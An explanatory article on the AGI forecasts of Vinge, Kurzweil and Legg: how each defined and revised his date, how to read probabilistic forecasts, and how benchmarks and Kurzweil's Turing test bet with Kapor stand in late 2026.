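# Decades-old fixed dates for human-level AI: Legg's 2028, Kurzweil's 2029 and Vinge's 2030

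## What are the three dates, and why do people argue about them?

Around the end of the twentieth century, three men each put a date on the arrival of machines at least as intelligent as people. Vernor Vinge gave 2030 as his outer limit, Ray Kurzweil gave 2029, and Shane Legg settled on 2028. For years most AI researchers ignored such dates or laughed at them. After 2022, AI systems improved so quickly that company heads and some forecasters began to name similar years. As of December 2026, none of the three years has arrived, so nobody can yet judge the forecasts right or wrong. People argue about how plausible the dates look and whether the reasoning behind them deserved more respect than it got.

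### The three forecasters

Vinge, who died in 2024, taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. The year 2030 is therefore the end of his range, but retellings often present it as his predicted date, as ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* does.

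Kurzweil is an American inventor who worked in the 1970s on a machine that reads print aloud for blind people. He now holds the title of AI Visionary at Google. In 1999, according to a 2024 TIME profile, he forecast that computers would match human intelligence in every domain by 2029. The Hungarian news report *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (itmania.hu, 2026) confirms that he still held to that date in September 2026.

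Legg co-founded DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google later bought, and is now its Chief AGI Scientist. He told TIME in 2023 that he had made his forecast more than two decades earlier, as a software engineer who had just read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He published numbers in 2009, and 2028 has been the year associated with him since. His date is no longer strictly fixed, because he moved his timeline forward on 25 November 2026, as VentureBeat reported in *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

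### Why people scoffed, and why they stopped

People had a long record of failed predictions about AI. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. A few years later the mathematician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" by the end of the century. Vinge knew this history and quoted Good. He also repeated a complaint by the writer Charles Platt that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years, and gave it as his reason for using calendar years. A forecast with a fixed year such as 2030 can be checked when that year arrives, instead of being pushed back each time someone repeats "within thirty years".

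In the comments under his December 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) told a reader that most of the researchers he knew who worked towards human-level AI kept the idea out of their papers, for fear that colleagues would label them cranks. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, objected that Josh Tenenbaum, whom he credited with strong expertise in both AI and neuroscience, disagreed very strongly with Legg's estimates. Legg replied that he hoped Tenenbaum was right, but said that the few people he had asked who followed both neuroscience and the growth of computing gave estimates close to his own. He conceded that this was quite likely a biased sample.

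The doubters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for work on neural networks. Legg told TIME that both thought he was "pretty crazy" to predict such a date.

Vinge expected this kind of reception. He wrote in 1993 that critics of machine intelligence would get good press for a while, since computers were still much weaker than brains and it was probably foolish to expect human-level results from them. The remark was shrewd, but it gives his date little support, because critics would have greeted a bad forecast the same way.

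Opinion shifted after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Hinton and Bengio reversed their earlier views in 2023 and put human-level AI five to twenty years away, a range of 2028 to 2043 that begins with Legg's date. Ordinary researchers also moved their forecasts closer, but by less. AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave even odds of this happening by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey.

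Since then, some prominent people have predicted almost the same dates. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, now expects human-level AI within two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029.

Meanwhile, the cautious side lost some of its authority. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls in *On being wrong about AI* that hardly anyone foresaw how far neural networks would go after 2012, and that most AI experts did not. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with what AI systems could do after 18 months. It found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress, and that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had been among the furthest below the mark. Company leaders mostly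 overestimated progress slightly. These results are a good reason to reconsider early dates, but a much weaker reason to believe any particular one, since critics' underestimates of progress in 2025 and 2026 don't show that a 1999 forecast is right about 2029.

### What exactly is supposed to arrive?

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do the range of cognitive tasks people can do, unlike a program that only plays chess or only transcribes speech. Legg helped popularize the term. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), a podcast interview, he recalls suggesting it to the researcher Ben Goertzel, who wanted a name for the old dream of thinking machines. It later turned out that another author had used the phrase in a 1997 paper. Legg meant it as the name of a field of study, but people online began to ask when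 "we will have AGI", using it to name a kind of machine, which required a definition. Legg concedes that perhaps he should have provided one at the time.

He now distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can at least do the cognitive things people can typically do. Full AGI covers everything human cognition can achieve, including feats such as a new theory in physics or a great symphony. To test for minimal AGI, he would first give a system a large set of tasks on which typical human performance is known, and a single failure would disqualify it. If it passed, a team with full access to the system's internals would have a month or two to look for any ordinary cognitive task it could not do. If the team found none, he would consider the system a minimal AGI for practical purposes.

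Legg's 2028 date is for minimal AGI, a lower bar than full AGI. He gives minimal AGI a 50% chance by that year and expects full AGI three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*.

Changing the definition of AGI can move a forecast by many years. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* for 2026 predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it. Lee (2026) objects in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that nobody will know how to score the prediction. Lee compares it with the forecast of a panel of experts and superforecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in spring 2026. The panel's definition requires a system that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a human costs, and its middle estimate is 2050. Some of the 23-year difference must come from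 the stricter definition and some presumably from real disagreement about the pace of progress, but the two dates alone don't show how much comes from each. Legg says in the podcast that when he questions people whose dates differ from his, he often finds that they mean something else by AGI, and sometimes that they agree with him about what will happen.

Vinge and Kurzweil also mean different things by "singularity". Vinge used the word for the break in history that would follow once greater-than-human intelligence existed. Such an intelligence could design a better one, and do it faster, so change would soon outrun anything people could foresee. ArtsJournal relates that he compared this to a black hole, where familiar laws stop working and an outside observer cannot see past the edge. Vinge noted that John von Neumann had used the word decades earlier, by Stanislaw Ulam's account, but thought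 that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, so rapid technical progress alone would not count. He thought this intelligence could come from AI, but also from computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain. Kurzweil uses the word for a merger of people with AI through brain-to-computer interfaces, which he dates to around 2045.

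The three dates are therefore for different events. Legg's 2028 is for a machine that does what people typically do, Kurzweil's 2029 is for a machine that equals people in every domain, and Vinge's 2030 is for an intelligence that surpasses people.

### How to read a forecast that comes with odds

A single year leaves out most of what a careful forecaster believes, which is usually a probability distribution that spreads the chances over many years. Waiting for a late train is a simple example.

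Suppose a commuter has noted how many minutes late the six o'clock train ran on each of twenty evenings. From best to worst, the delays were 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 15, 20, 28 and 60. The mode, or most common delay, is 3 minutes. The median, with half the evenings on either side of it, is 5. The mean, or ordinary average, is 10, and the 60-minute delay alone contributes 3 of those 10 minutes. Each is a reasonable answer to the question "how late will it be?" They differ because the delays have a long tail on one side, since a train can be an hour late but can hardly be an hour early. Forecasts of new technology tend to have the same lopsided shape.

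If we leave out the best and worst evenings, the other eighteen, which are 90% of the record, lie between 1 and 28 minutes. That span is a 90% interval. It is more useful to a passenger than any of the single figures because it shows how unsure the commuter is.

Legg's 2009 estimates follow this pattern. His mode was about 2025, but his mean was 2028 because he gave some probability to the 2030s. His 90% interval ran from 2018 to 2036. Later accounts treat 2028 as the median, including Fortune (2025), which calls it his "median forecast". An arrival in 2033 would be five years later than 2028 but still within his 2009 interval.

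Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated odds match how often the predicted events happen. If the commuter's interval is a good one, about eighteen of the next twenty trains should fall inside it. AGI will arrive at most once, so we can't check a forecast of its date this way. The forecasters' other predictions help a little. In 1990 Kurzweil correctly predicted that a computer would beat the best human chess player before 2000, but he was wrong that speech-to-text would dominate writing by 2009. Measuring anyone's calibration would take far more cases than these two.

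The train example also shows why a date that never moves bothers people. Suppose it is ten past six and the train still hasn't come. Only the evenings with delays of 12, 15, 20, 28 and 60 minutes are now relevant, and their median delay is 20 minutes. The commuter has learned only that the train isn't here yet, but the time by which it has even odds of arriving has moved from five past six to twenty past. Every year without AGI ought to push a forecast later in the same way, unless good news about AI moves it earlier by about as much.

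### Four explanations

One possible explanation for why dates from the 1990s look respectable in 2026 is that the forecasters identified what drives progress in AI and drew roughly the right conclusion from it. Evidence for this would be reasoning they wrote down in advance, whose intermediate predictions came true on schedule and for the reasons they gave.

Another explanation is luck, combined with a selection effect. Many people have guessed at this date, some guesses were bound to end up looking good, and those are the ones people remember. Luck becomes a more likely explanation if the full set of old forecasts turns out to be large and widely scattered, with the misses as well argued as the hits. The comments under Legg's 2009 post contain a small example of this selection. A reader named Tim Tyler pointed out that his own estimate, from October 2008, gave the same year as Legg's. People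 usually quote Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, rather than Tyler.

Anchoring means staying too close to an initial number when new evidence calls for a larger change. An anchored forecaster would keep the same year despite news that should have shifted it, while the reasons for it or the definition of the event changed. Some forecasters, such as the AI Futures Project, a group that models when AI will automate programming at the leading companies, instead publish regular revisions. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains which new methods and data went into the group's latest one.

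Finally, a self-fulfilling forecast helps to cause the event it predicts, because people act on it. Evidence that the dates are self-fulfilling would include careers, laboratories and money that can be traced to them and that would otherwise have gone elsewhere or come later. There is at least some evidence of this kind, since TIME reports that Kurzweil's books inspired Legg and Jan Leike, a leading researcher at the AI company Anthropic, to devote their careers to AI.

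More than one of these is probably true. Kurzweil might have been right about computing power and lucky about the software. Legg might have taken a sound estimate from Kurzweil, held to it more firmly than the evidence justified, and then helped build the laboratory that made it roughly correct. The charge of anchoring concerns how someone handles evidence, so it could be correct even if AGI arrives on the last day of 2028. Legg's reasoning may also have been good even if 2028 ends without minimal AGI, since even odds leave a 50% chance of that outcome.

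## What exactly did each man predict, and did he really never change it?

The three men's reputation for never changing their predictions is at best partly deserved. Vinge kept his range of years when he reviewed it in 2003, but he defined the predicted event more loosely. Kurzweil has held to 2029 since 1999, but in 1990 he gave a 50-year range, and he has described what will happen in 2029 in several different ways. Legg's year was 2025 for the first ten years. He began to quote 2028 in 2009, gave it even odds in 2011, and raised those odds in November 2026.

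### Vinge's range, and the earlier date inside it

Vinge presented his paper at the end of March 1993, and the magazine *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version that winter. In that version, *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that, based on the steady progress of computer hardware, he believed greater-than-human intelligence would come "during the next thirty years". The more specific sentence about 2005 and 2030 came immediately after.

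The two statements have different deadlines. Thirty years from March 1993 ended in March 2023, almost eight years before the end of 2030. Later in the essay, Vinge remarked that he would feel more comfortable watching these events from a distance of a thousand years "instead of twenty", which would have meant 2013. He probably didn't intend this wry aside as a forecast, but it fits the range, whose midpoint is 2017. A single year between 2013 and 2023 would represent Vinge's prediction better than 2030. Nobody had built a greater-than-human intelligence by March 2023, so his thirty-year statement was wrong, but the range doesn't end for another four years.

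Vinge attached no probability to either statement. "I'll be surprised" could mean that he gave the years outside his range a 20% chance or a 2% chance. He also said only that he would be surprised if the event occurred after 2030, which doesn't cover the possibility that it never occurs. He took that possibility seriously. He cited philosophers' arguments against machine minds and described a workshop in August 1992 where a minority of participants suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assume. If they were right, he wrote, the computers of the day might be ten orders of magnitude (a factor of ten billion) short of a brain. Engineers would then fail to automate the design of better hardware, its progress would level off early in the 2000s, and there might be no singularity. So if the event had not occurred by the start of 2031, that would not, strictly speaking, contradict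 his sentence about 2030, though it would contradict the belief he stated just before it.

Exactly what Vinge was forecasting is also unclear. He gave no separate date for human-level AI. He thought that if people could build a machine equal to a human mind, they could build a more intelligent one shortly afterwards, so his range covers both. The superhuman intelligence didn't have to be a machine, either. Vinge thought it "very likely" that people would reach it more easily by amplifying their own intelligence with computers than by building a pure AI. He added that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get the top score on any written intelligence test. He clearly didn't think the singularity had happened by 1993, so he must have required more than a top score, but he never said what. The essay therefore gives little help in deciding whether a team of scientists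 and AI systems in 2030 would count as a superhuman intelligence.

Ten years later, Vinge annotated the text, and the notes appeared in 2013 in an anthology, *The Transhumanist Reader*. Under the sentence about 2005 and 2030, Vinge (2013), in *Technological Singularity*, noted that in 2003 he still thought the range reasonable, even though 2005 was only two years away.

His other notes affected the forecast more than this one. He wrote that the original essay had missed what he now considered the strongest argument against a singularity: people might get the raw computing power and still be unable to organize it into anything superhuman. He turned this into a half-joking law that the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system grows in proportion to the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware. A logarithm rises by the same amount each time the underlying quantity is multiplied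 by ten. If hardware became ten times better every five years, it would be a thousand times better after fifteen, but under Vinge's law the software would have gained only three equal steps. Exponential progress in chips would produce slow, steady progress in what computers can do, and a forecast based on hardware would be much too early.

Vinge therefore suggested watching, in the coming years, progress with large software projects and progress in applying ideas from biology to massively parallel computer systems. The second trend fairly describes the neural networks behind today's AI. He did not say how far either trend would have to go, or by when, for the range to stay reasonable.

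Vinge also made the event itself less definite. In 1993 he wrote that the singularity would probably happen faster than any technical revolution so far. His 2003 revision kept the date range word for word, but its notes distinguished a hard takeoff, in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a soft takeoff, which takes decades and perhaps more than a century. Unlike a hard takeoff, a soft one would have no clear date, because it would start in one generation and finish in another, and people could argue for years about whether it had happened "by 2030".

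In 2007 Vinge gave a talk for the Long Now Foundation, a group that promotes long-term thinking, about what the future might look like without a singularity. He still thought a singularity was the most likely outcome, barring a catastrophe, but he thought people should prepare for the alternative. He died in March 2024, a year after his thirty-year period ended and more than six years before the last date in his range.

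### Kurzweil's one year and several events

In his first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), Kurzweil expected a computer to pass the Turing test between 2020 and 2070. In this test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. Kurzweil took a pass as a sign of human-level intelligence. His later date of 2029 is near the start of the 1990 range, so at some point in the 1990s he became more precise and, on the whole, more optimistic.

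Kurzweil's single-year forecast of 2029 comes from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which described life in 2009, 2019 and 2029. He predicted that by 2019 people would report computers passing the Turing test, but in trials that informed observers would not accept. By 2029 computers would routinely pass versions that seemed valid, though he expected people to still argue about whether machine intelligence equalled human intelligence in all its diversity. That is more guarded than the forecast TIME attributed to him in 2024, that computers would match people in every domain by 2029.

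Kurzweil made his forecast testable in 2002, when Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet him $20,000 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, each of three judges interviews four candidates, one computer and three people, for two hours apiece. The computer has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human. It also has to do at least as well as two of the three people when the judges rank the candidates from most to least human. A chatbot that can fool a stranger for five minutes might easily fail this test. Vinge's forecast has never had an agreed test like this. But we can infer little about Kurzweil's confidence from the bet, since an even-money bet makes sense for anyone who thinks he has a better than 50% chance of winning. He has generally sounded far surer than that, without giving a number.

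In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, a slightly looser wording of his 2029 forecast, and he put the singularity in 2045. He has had both dates since then, and people sometimes mix them up.

By 2024 Kurzweil was describing 2029 differently. In a *Guardian* interview that June, he told Zoë Corbyn that human-level intelligence generally meant the ability of the most skilled people in a given field, and that AI would reach it in most respects by 2029. He allowed that the best people might stay ahead for a few years after that at a handful of things, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays or having deep new philosophical insights. He also called his date conservative. He had still not changed it in September 2026, as the Hungarian report in the previous section confirms.

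Kurzweil has kept the same year for 27 years, but the event he predicts has changed from AI holding a convincing conversation to AI matching the best people in nearly every field. The second is much harder, so the forecast is now bolder, and it would be unfair to accuse him of making the prediction easier to protect his date. But he did not announce the change as a revision, and he allows for a few fields to come after 2029, which gives him leeway that the 2002 rules of his bet with Kapor do not. At the end of 2029 he could win the bet and still be wrong about AI matching the experts. He could also be right about most fields and wrong about a few, and claim, with some justification, that he had allowed for this.

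### Legg's first year was 2025

Legg's forecast is the best documented of the three from 2009 onwards, but its origin is less clear. In his December 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he wrote that he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025 for the last ten years. A year later he called it his longest-running prediction and dated it to 1999. But in 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he had formed the underlying beliefs around 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book came out in 1999, so either date could be correct. The difference is small, but it shows that the account of the forecast's first decade relies on Legg's later recollections.

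More importantly, Legg's predicted year was 2025 from about 1999 to 2009, and nobody then associated him with 2028. The blogger Al Fin responded to the post at the time with *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, which has "2025!" in its title and mentions 2028 only as the far end of a range.

Legg arrived at 2028 when he tried to be more careful and turn his hunch into a full probability distribution. The mode was still 2025, but the mean was 2028. He explained in the post that he had not become more pessimistic, so the later year reflects only a switch from the mode to the mean.

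Legg's older date, 2025, has now passed. In a podcast that Google DeepMind released on 11 December 2025, he said that AI had not yet reached even his minimal standard. It still failed at things we would expect most people to manage, such as learning new skills over a long period or working out which of two cars in a picture is really the bigger one. If he had kept predicting only the year 2025, as he had since 1999, his prediction would have failed. But since 2009 he has given a probability distribution, and that forecast has not failed because it always made an arrival after 2025 likely.

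In the 2009 post, Legg also predicted, in brackets, that when AGI arrived, sceptics would deny it. Seventeen years later, he himself denied that AGI had arrived.

### The tail grew while the headline stayed

At the end of 2011 Legg announced on his blog that he would "once again" leave his prediction unchanged. It was a log-normal distribution, which rises quickly to a peak and then falls slowly, with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. He assumed that nothing crazy would happen, like a nuclear war. He also expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, by which he meant a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language rather than having them programmed in, and that could solve simple new problems.

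In the same year, he gave what looks like a different forecast when he answered a list of questions about the risks of AI. He put the chance of human-level machine intelligence at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050.

In December 2009, Legg's 90% interval ran from 2018 to 2036. If he split the remaining 10% evenly between the two ends, as people usually do, he gave a 5% chance to an arrival after 2036. In 2011 he gave a 10% chance to an arrival after 2050, and therefore more than that to one after 2036, so he had at least doubled the chance of a long wait. An even split would also mean that he had raised the chance of an arrival by 2018 from 5% to 10%. He may not have split the 10% evenly, and one reader who had seen a graph of the 2009 curve took it to mean a 95% chance by 2045. Even on that reading, his 2011 answer made a late arrival more likely.

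Legg did not explain the difference. Carl Shulman had objected under the 2009 post that 90% confidence in so narrow a window needed a good explanation of why other well-informed people disagreed, and this may have persuaded Legg. Or Legg may have answered a questionnaire quickly without checking his answers against his curve. He called the prediction unchanged that December, so he either didn't notice the difference or didn't think it mattered.

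In his blog posts, Legg gave 2028 as the mean of his forecast, but in the questionnaire, as in later accounts, it was the median. The median of a log-normal distribution always comes before the mean, so 2028 can't be exactly both for the same curve, though the gap may be only a year or so and Legg was rounding. He said in the Google DeepMind podcast that anyone could find his 50-50 forecast for 2028 on his blog from 2009. He was misremembering slightly, because the blog gives 2028 as the mean and doesn't mention even odds.

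In 2011, Legg was asked to assume no wars, no disasters and favourable political and economic development, which makes the odds higher than they would be without those assumptions. If he had thought there was a one-in-ten chance of a disaster that would stop AI research until after 2028, his overall chance for that year would have been 45%. When he says 50% now, he usually mentions no such condition, so the same figure has become a slightly stronger claim.

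### From "roughly human level" to minimal AGI

In 2009 Legg did not say what "roughly human level" meant. In 2011 he called "human level" a "rather vague term" and said that a machine would no doubt be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. In his 2008 doctoral thesis, he had tried to define intelligence mathematically as how well an agent performs across a vast range of possible environments, with simpler environments counting for more.

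He told Patel in 2023 that this measure had two problems as a practical standard. Nobody can compute it exactly, and it depends on which "reference machine" one chooses, meaning the basic computer used to measure how simple an environment is. A different reference machine weights tasks differently, which can change the result. He had come to think the sensible fix was to use human intelligence, in the kind of world humans live in, as the point of comparison.

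By the time of that interview, Legg was defining AGI as a machine that could do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do, "possibly more". He didn't think any single achievement would prove that a machine qualified, and he rejected Patel's suggestions of finishing the video game Minecraft or scoring 100% on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. He wanted a broad set of tests followed by a deliberate search for failures. He put the chance of such a machine by 2028 at 50%.

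By "by 2028", Legg meant the end of that year: he joked that in 2029 somebody would tell him he had been wrong, and he would have to remind them he had only said 50%. He added that he would not be surprised if AGI took longer, because research often runs into unexpected problems. Vinge, by contrast, said he would be surprised if the event he predicted came after 2030.

In December 2025 Legg began to attach the date to "minimal AGI". I don't think he has retreated to an easier target in the years after 2023, although the new term makes it look that way at first.

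Legg's 2023 definition of AGI and his 2025 definition of minimal AGI are almost word for word the same, and so are the tests he proposed for them. In 2025 he added a higher level, full AGI, and gave it a later date. Nobody can tell whether he meant minimal AGI in his 2009 and 2011 predictions, because "roughly human level" could fairly be read as either a typical person's ability or the whole range of human ability.

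In the same podcast Legg guessed that minimal AGI was "probably about two" years away, though it might be one or five. He was still giving even odds for the end of 2028, but two years from December 2025 is the end of 2027, so he may already have been leaning towards an earlier date.

### The revision of November 2026

Legg had not changed his forecast by September 2026. OpenAI had released its model GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, declared that the AGI era had begun. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. Legg disagreed in an interview with the *Financial Times*. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview, he thought that Astra fell short even of OpenAI's own definition of AGI, a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive work, and he again gave minimal AGI a 50%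 chance by 2028.

Legg gave the interview in the same week that Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays about AGI, where he is one of three directors. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the launch essay, in which the directors define AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. That is much closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal AGI, which is what his date refers to. Combining the interview's date with the essay's definition would therefore credit him with a forecast he has never made.

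Ten weeks later, on 25 November, he changed the odds. According to a news aggregator's account of his posts on X, he now put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at about 65%.

Read literally, "before 2028" moves the deadline from the end of 2028 to the end of 2027, only thirteen months after he wrote. He would then have both raised the odds and shortened the time, which is a large change for ten weeks. If he was using the phrase loosely to mean the old deadline, he had only raised the odds from 50% to 65%. On either reading, 2028 no longer describes his forecast well, because his 50% date must be earlier than his 65% date.

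| | Vinge | Kurzweil | Legg |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Headline year** | None of his own. He expected the event within thirty years of 1993, and others made 2030 "his date" | 2029 since 1999 | 2025 until 2009, then 2028. His even-odds point has been earlier since November 2026 |
| **Spread** | 2005 to 2030, which he still thought reasonable in 2003 | 2020 to 2070 in 1990, then a single year. In 2024 he allowed a few more years for some skills | 90% interval of 2018 to 2036 in 2009. In 2011, a 10% chance by 2018 and 90% by 2050 |
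| **Event** | Greater-than-human intelligence by any route. In 2003 he added that the transition might take decades | Passing the Turing test, later matching the most skilled people in most respects | "Roughly human level" in 2009, what people can typically do in 2023, the same under the name "minimal AGI" in 2025 |
| **Probability** | None, only "surprised" | None, though he took an even-money bet in 2002 | 50% by 2028 from 2011 to September 2026, then about 65% "before 2028" |
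| **Conditions** | That a singularity is possible at all | None stated with the date | No war or disaster in 2011, seldom mentioned since |

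## How do the dates stand at the end of 2026?

At the start of December 2026, Legg's deadline is 25 months away, Kurzweil's 37 and Vinge's 49. None of the three predicted events has happened. The best AI systems match or beat typical people on many short tasks, but they get some very easy ones wrong, which is enough to fail Legg's test. A chatbot has passed a five-minute Turing test, but Kurzweil's bet requires two hours with each judge. AI has also proved theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove. That makes it superhuman in one field, which is less than Vinge predicted.

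### Legg: a machine with no surprising failures

For Legg to be right, some system would have to pass both stages of his test by the end of 2028. The first stage is a set of ordinary tasks, and the second is a team's search for failures. In the Google DeepMind podcast, Legg imagined thousands of tests in the first stage. He said a system at this level would be "no longer failing in ways that we would find surprising" in a person.

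On 24 November 2026, researchers at Google published a similar test, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. To choose their starting questions, the researchers tried each candidate four times on each of five models from earlier in the year, and kept only those that a model got wrong at least once. Reviewers also had to agree that the task was simple, that it needed no expertise and that failing it would look absurd. Each question belongs to a family of four close variants.

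The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries and on every variant in a family of questions, they averaged 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score on this stricter measure, 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. It fell short on about ten of the exam's 136 families.

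Legg said that failing any one task means failing the test. Read strictly, that rule fails even the best model, but it would also fail people, who make mistakes on easy questions too. *FlowBench* (2026) tested people and models on how objects in a scene would be arranged after a movement. On questions about relations, such as which of two objects is closer, people scored 87.2% and GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2%. On questions that involve a distance threshold, such as how many objects are near another, people scored 71.3% and the model 85.6%. The people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, so their scores are only roughly comparable. The human score on SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 everyday puzzles and trick questions, is 83.7%, but only nine people were tested. The claim on its website that this score beat every model has since been struck out.

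A fairer version of Legg's rule would compare a model's consistency with a typical person's. Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that most people can do, but one person might not get every variant right every time. Their 85.8% figure therefore doesn't mean that the best models are 14 points below people.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the exam, and giving models more time to reason helped far less there than on text. A year earlier, Legg had said that models were weak at visual reasoning, such as counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram. Together with the *FlowBench* results, this suggests that the weakness has narrowed. Models now judge distances and positions well, but they still miscount or misread what an image shows.

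Legg's other example was continual learning, which any new job requires. He expected visual reasoning to improve when companies collected more data of the right kind, but he thought continual learning might need new algorithms. A system might store new information in something like an episodic memory, and later training would work it into the underlying model. *Humanity's First Exam* contains only single questions and answers, so a model could get a perfect score and still be unable to learn a job. Legg's second stage would be better at revealing this weakness, because a team with two months could try to teach the system a job.

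Google has also started a search for failures that looks a little like the second stage. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes a three-week public contest with $50,000 in prizes for people who find tasks that leading models still fail. Legg's team would have more time and could look inside the system. At present it wouldn't need either advantage, because Kelly and colleagues have already found easy questions that the best models get wrong. Legg's date depends on whether such questions become very hard to find in the next two years. He thinks the odds of that are better than even, and he raised his estimate in November.

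### Kurzweil: two hours with each of three judges

Of the three forecasts, only Kurzweil's has written rules for deciding who was right. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the terms of his bet with Mitch Kapor. Each of three judges interviews four candidates, one computer and three people, for two hours each, making 24 hours of interviews in total. The computer must convince two of the judges that it is human, and its median rank must be at least as good as that of two of the three people.

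Suppose the judges place the computer second, second and third, so its median place is second. If the three people's median places are first, third and fourth, the computer passes this part because it has beaten two of them, even though one person seemed more human.

A committee of three chooses the judges and the human candidates. Kurzweil and Kapor each pick one member, and those two pick the third, so Kapor's side has a say in how demanding the judges are. The rules also require everyone who counts as a human to have an intelligence that machines haven't enhanced, even through an external computer. By 2029, the committee may have trouble agreeing on who qualifies.

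The bet is still open. Under *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the $20,000 goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. Kurzweil can call a test before the final one in 2029, but he would have to find the money for it. Each session consists of at least three full trials, or 72 hours of interviews, and the general rules don't set how many of them the computer must pass. He has little reason to pay for an early attempt when he can wait for better models, so the lack of a winner in 2026 is almost no evidence about whether a computer could pass today.

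On the prediction site Metaculus, 524 forecasters together gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning his bet, in a question titled *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020). But on a separate question about a "long, informed, adversarial Turing test", the site's middle estimate was April 2029, with a range that ran to December 2033. That leaves a fair chance of a first pass after 2029, which is hard to reconcile with 85%. The forecasters may have thought the bet's test was easier than the other one, or different people may have answered the two questions.

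The best experimental evidence comes from a much shorter test. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. In each game, an interrogator messaged a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. They analyzed 1,023 games.

| AI system | How often interrogators took it for the human |
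|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with instructions to play a persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same instructions | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without them | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without them | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without them | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 scored above the 50% that guessing would give, so interrogators took it for the human more often than they took the real person it was paired with. ELIZA's low score shows that they weren't simply guessing.

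This result doesn't meet the terms of the bet. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages, while a judge with two hours would have nearly thirty times as long. The interrogators were ordinary participants, and most made small talk. Only 12% tested the candidates' knowledge or reasoning. Those who wrote something strange or tried known tricks for making chatbots ignore their instructions were right most often. Judges whom Kapor's side had helped to choose would presumably know those tricks. The persona was a shy 19-year-old who used slang and mostly gave answers of fewer than five words. It would be much harder to keep that up for two hours with a judge who wanted a real conversation.

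In one respect, though, the short test was harder than the bet. GPT-4.5 had to seem more human than the one person it was compared with, while Kurzweil's computer can seem less human than one of the three people and still pass. GPT-4.5 also dates from February 2025, and companies have released far more capable models since. So a current system could quite possibly win the bet with careful preparation. Jones and Bergen left longer tests and expert judges to future work.

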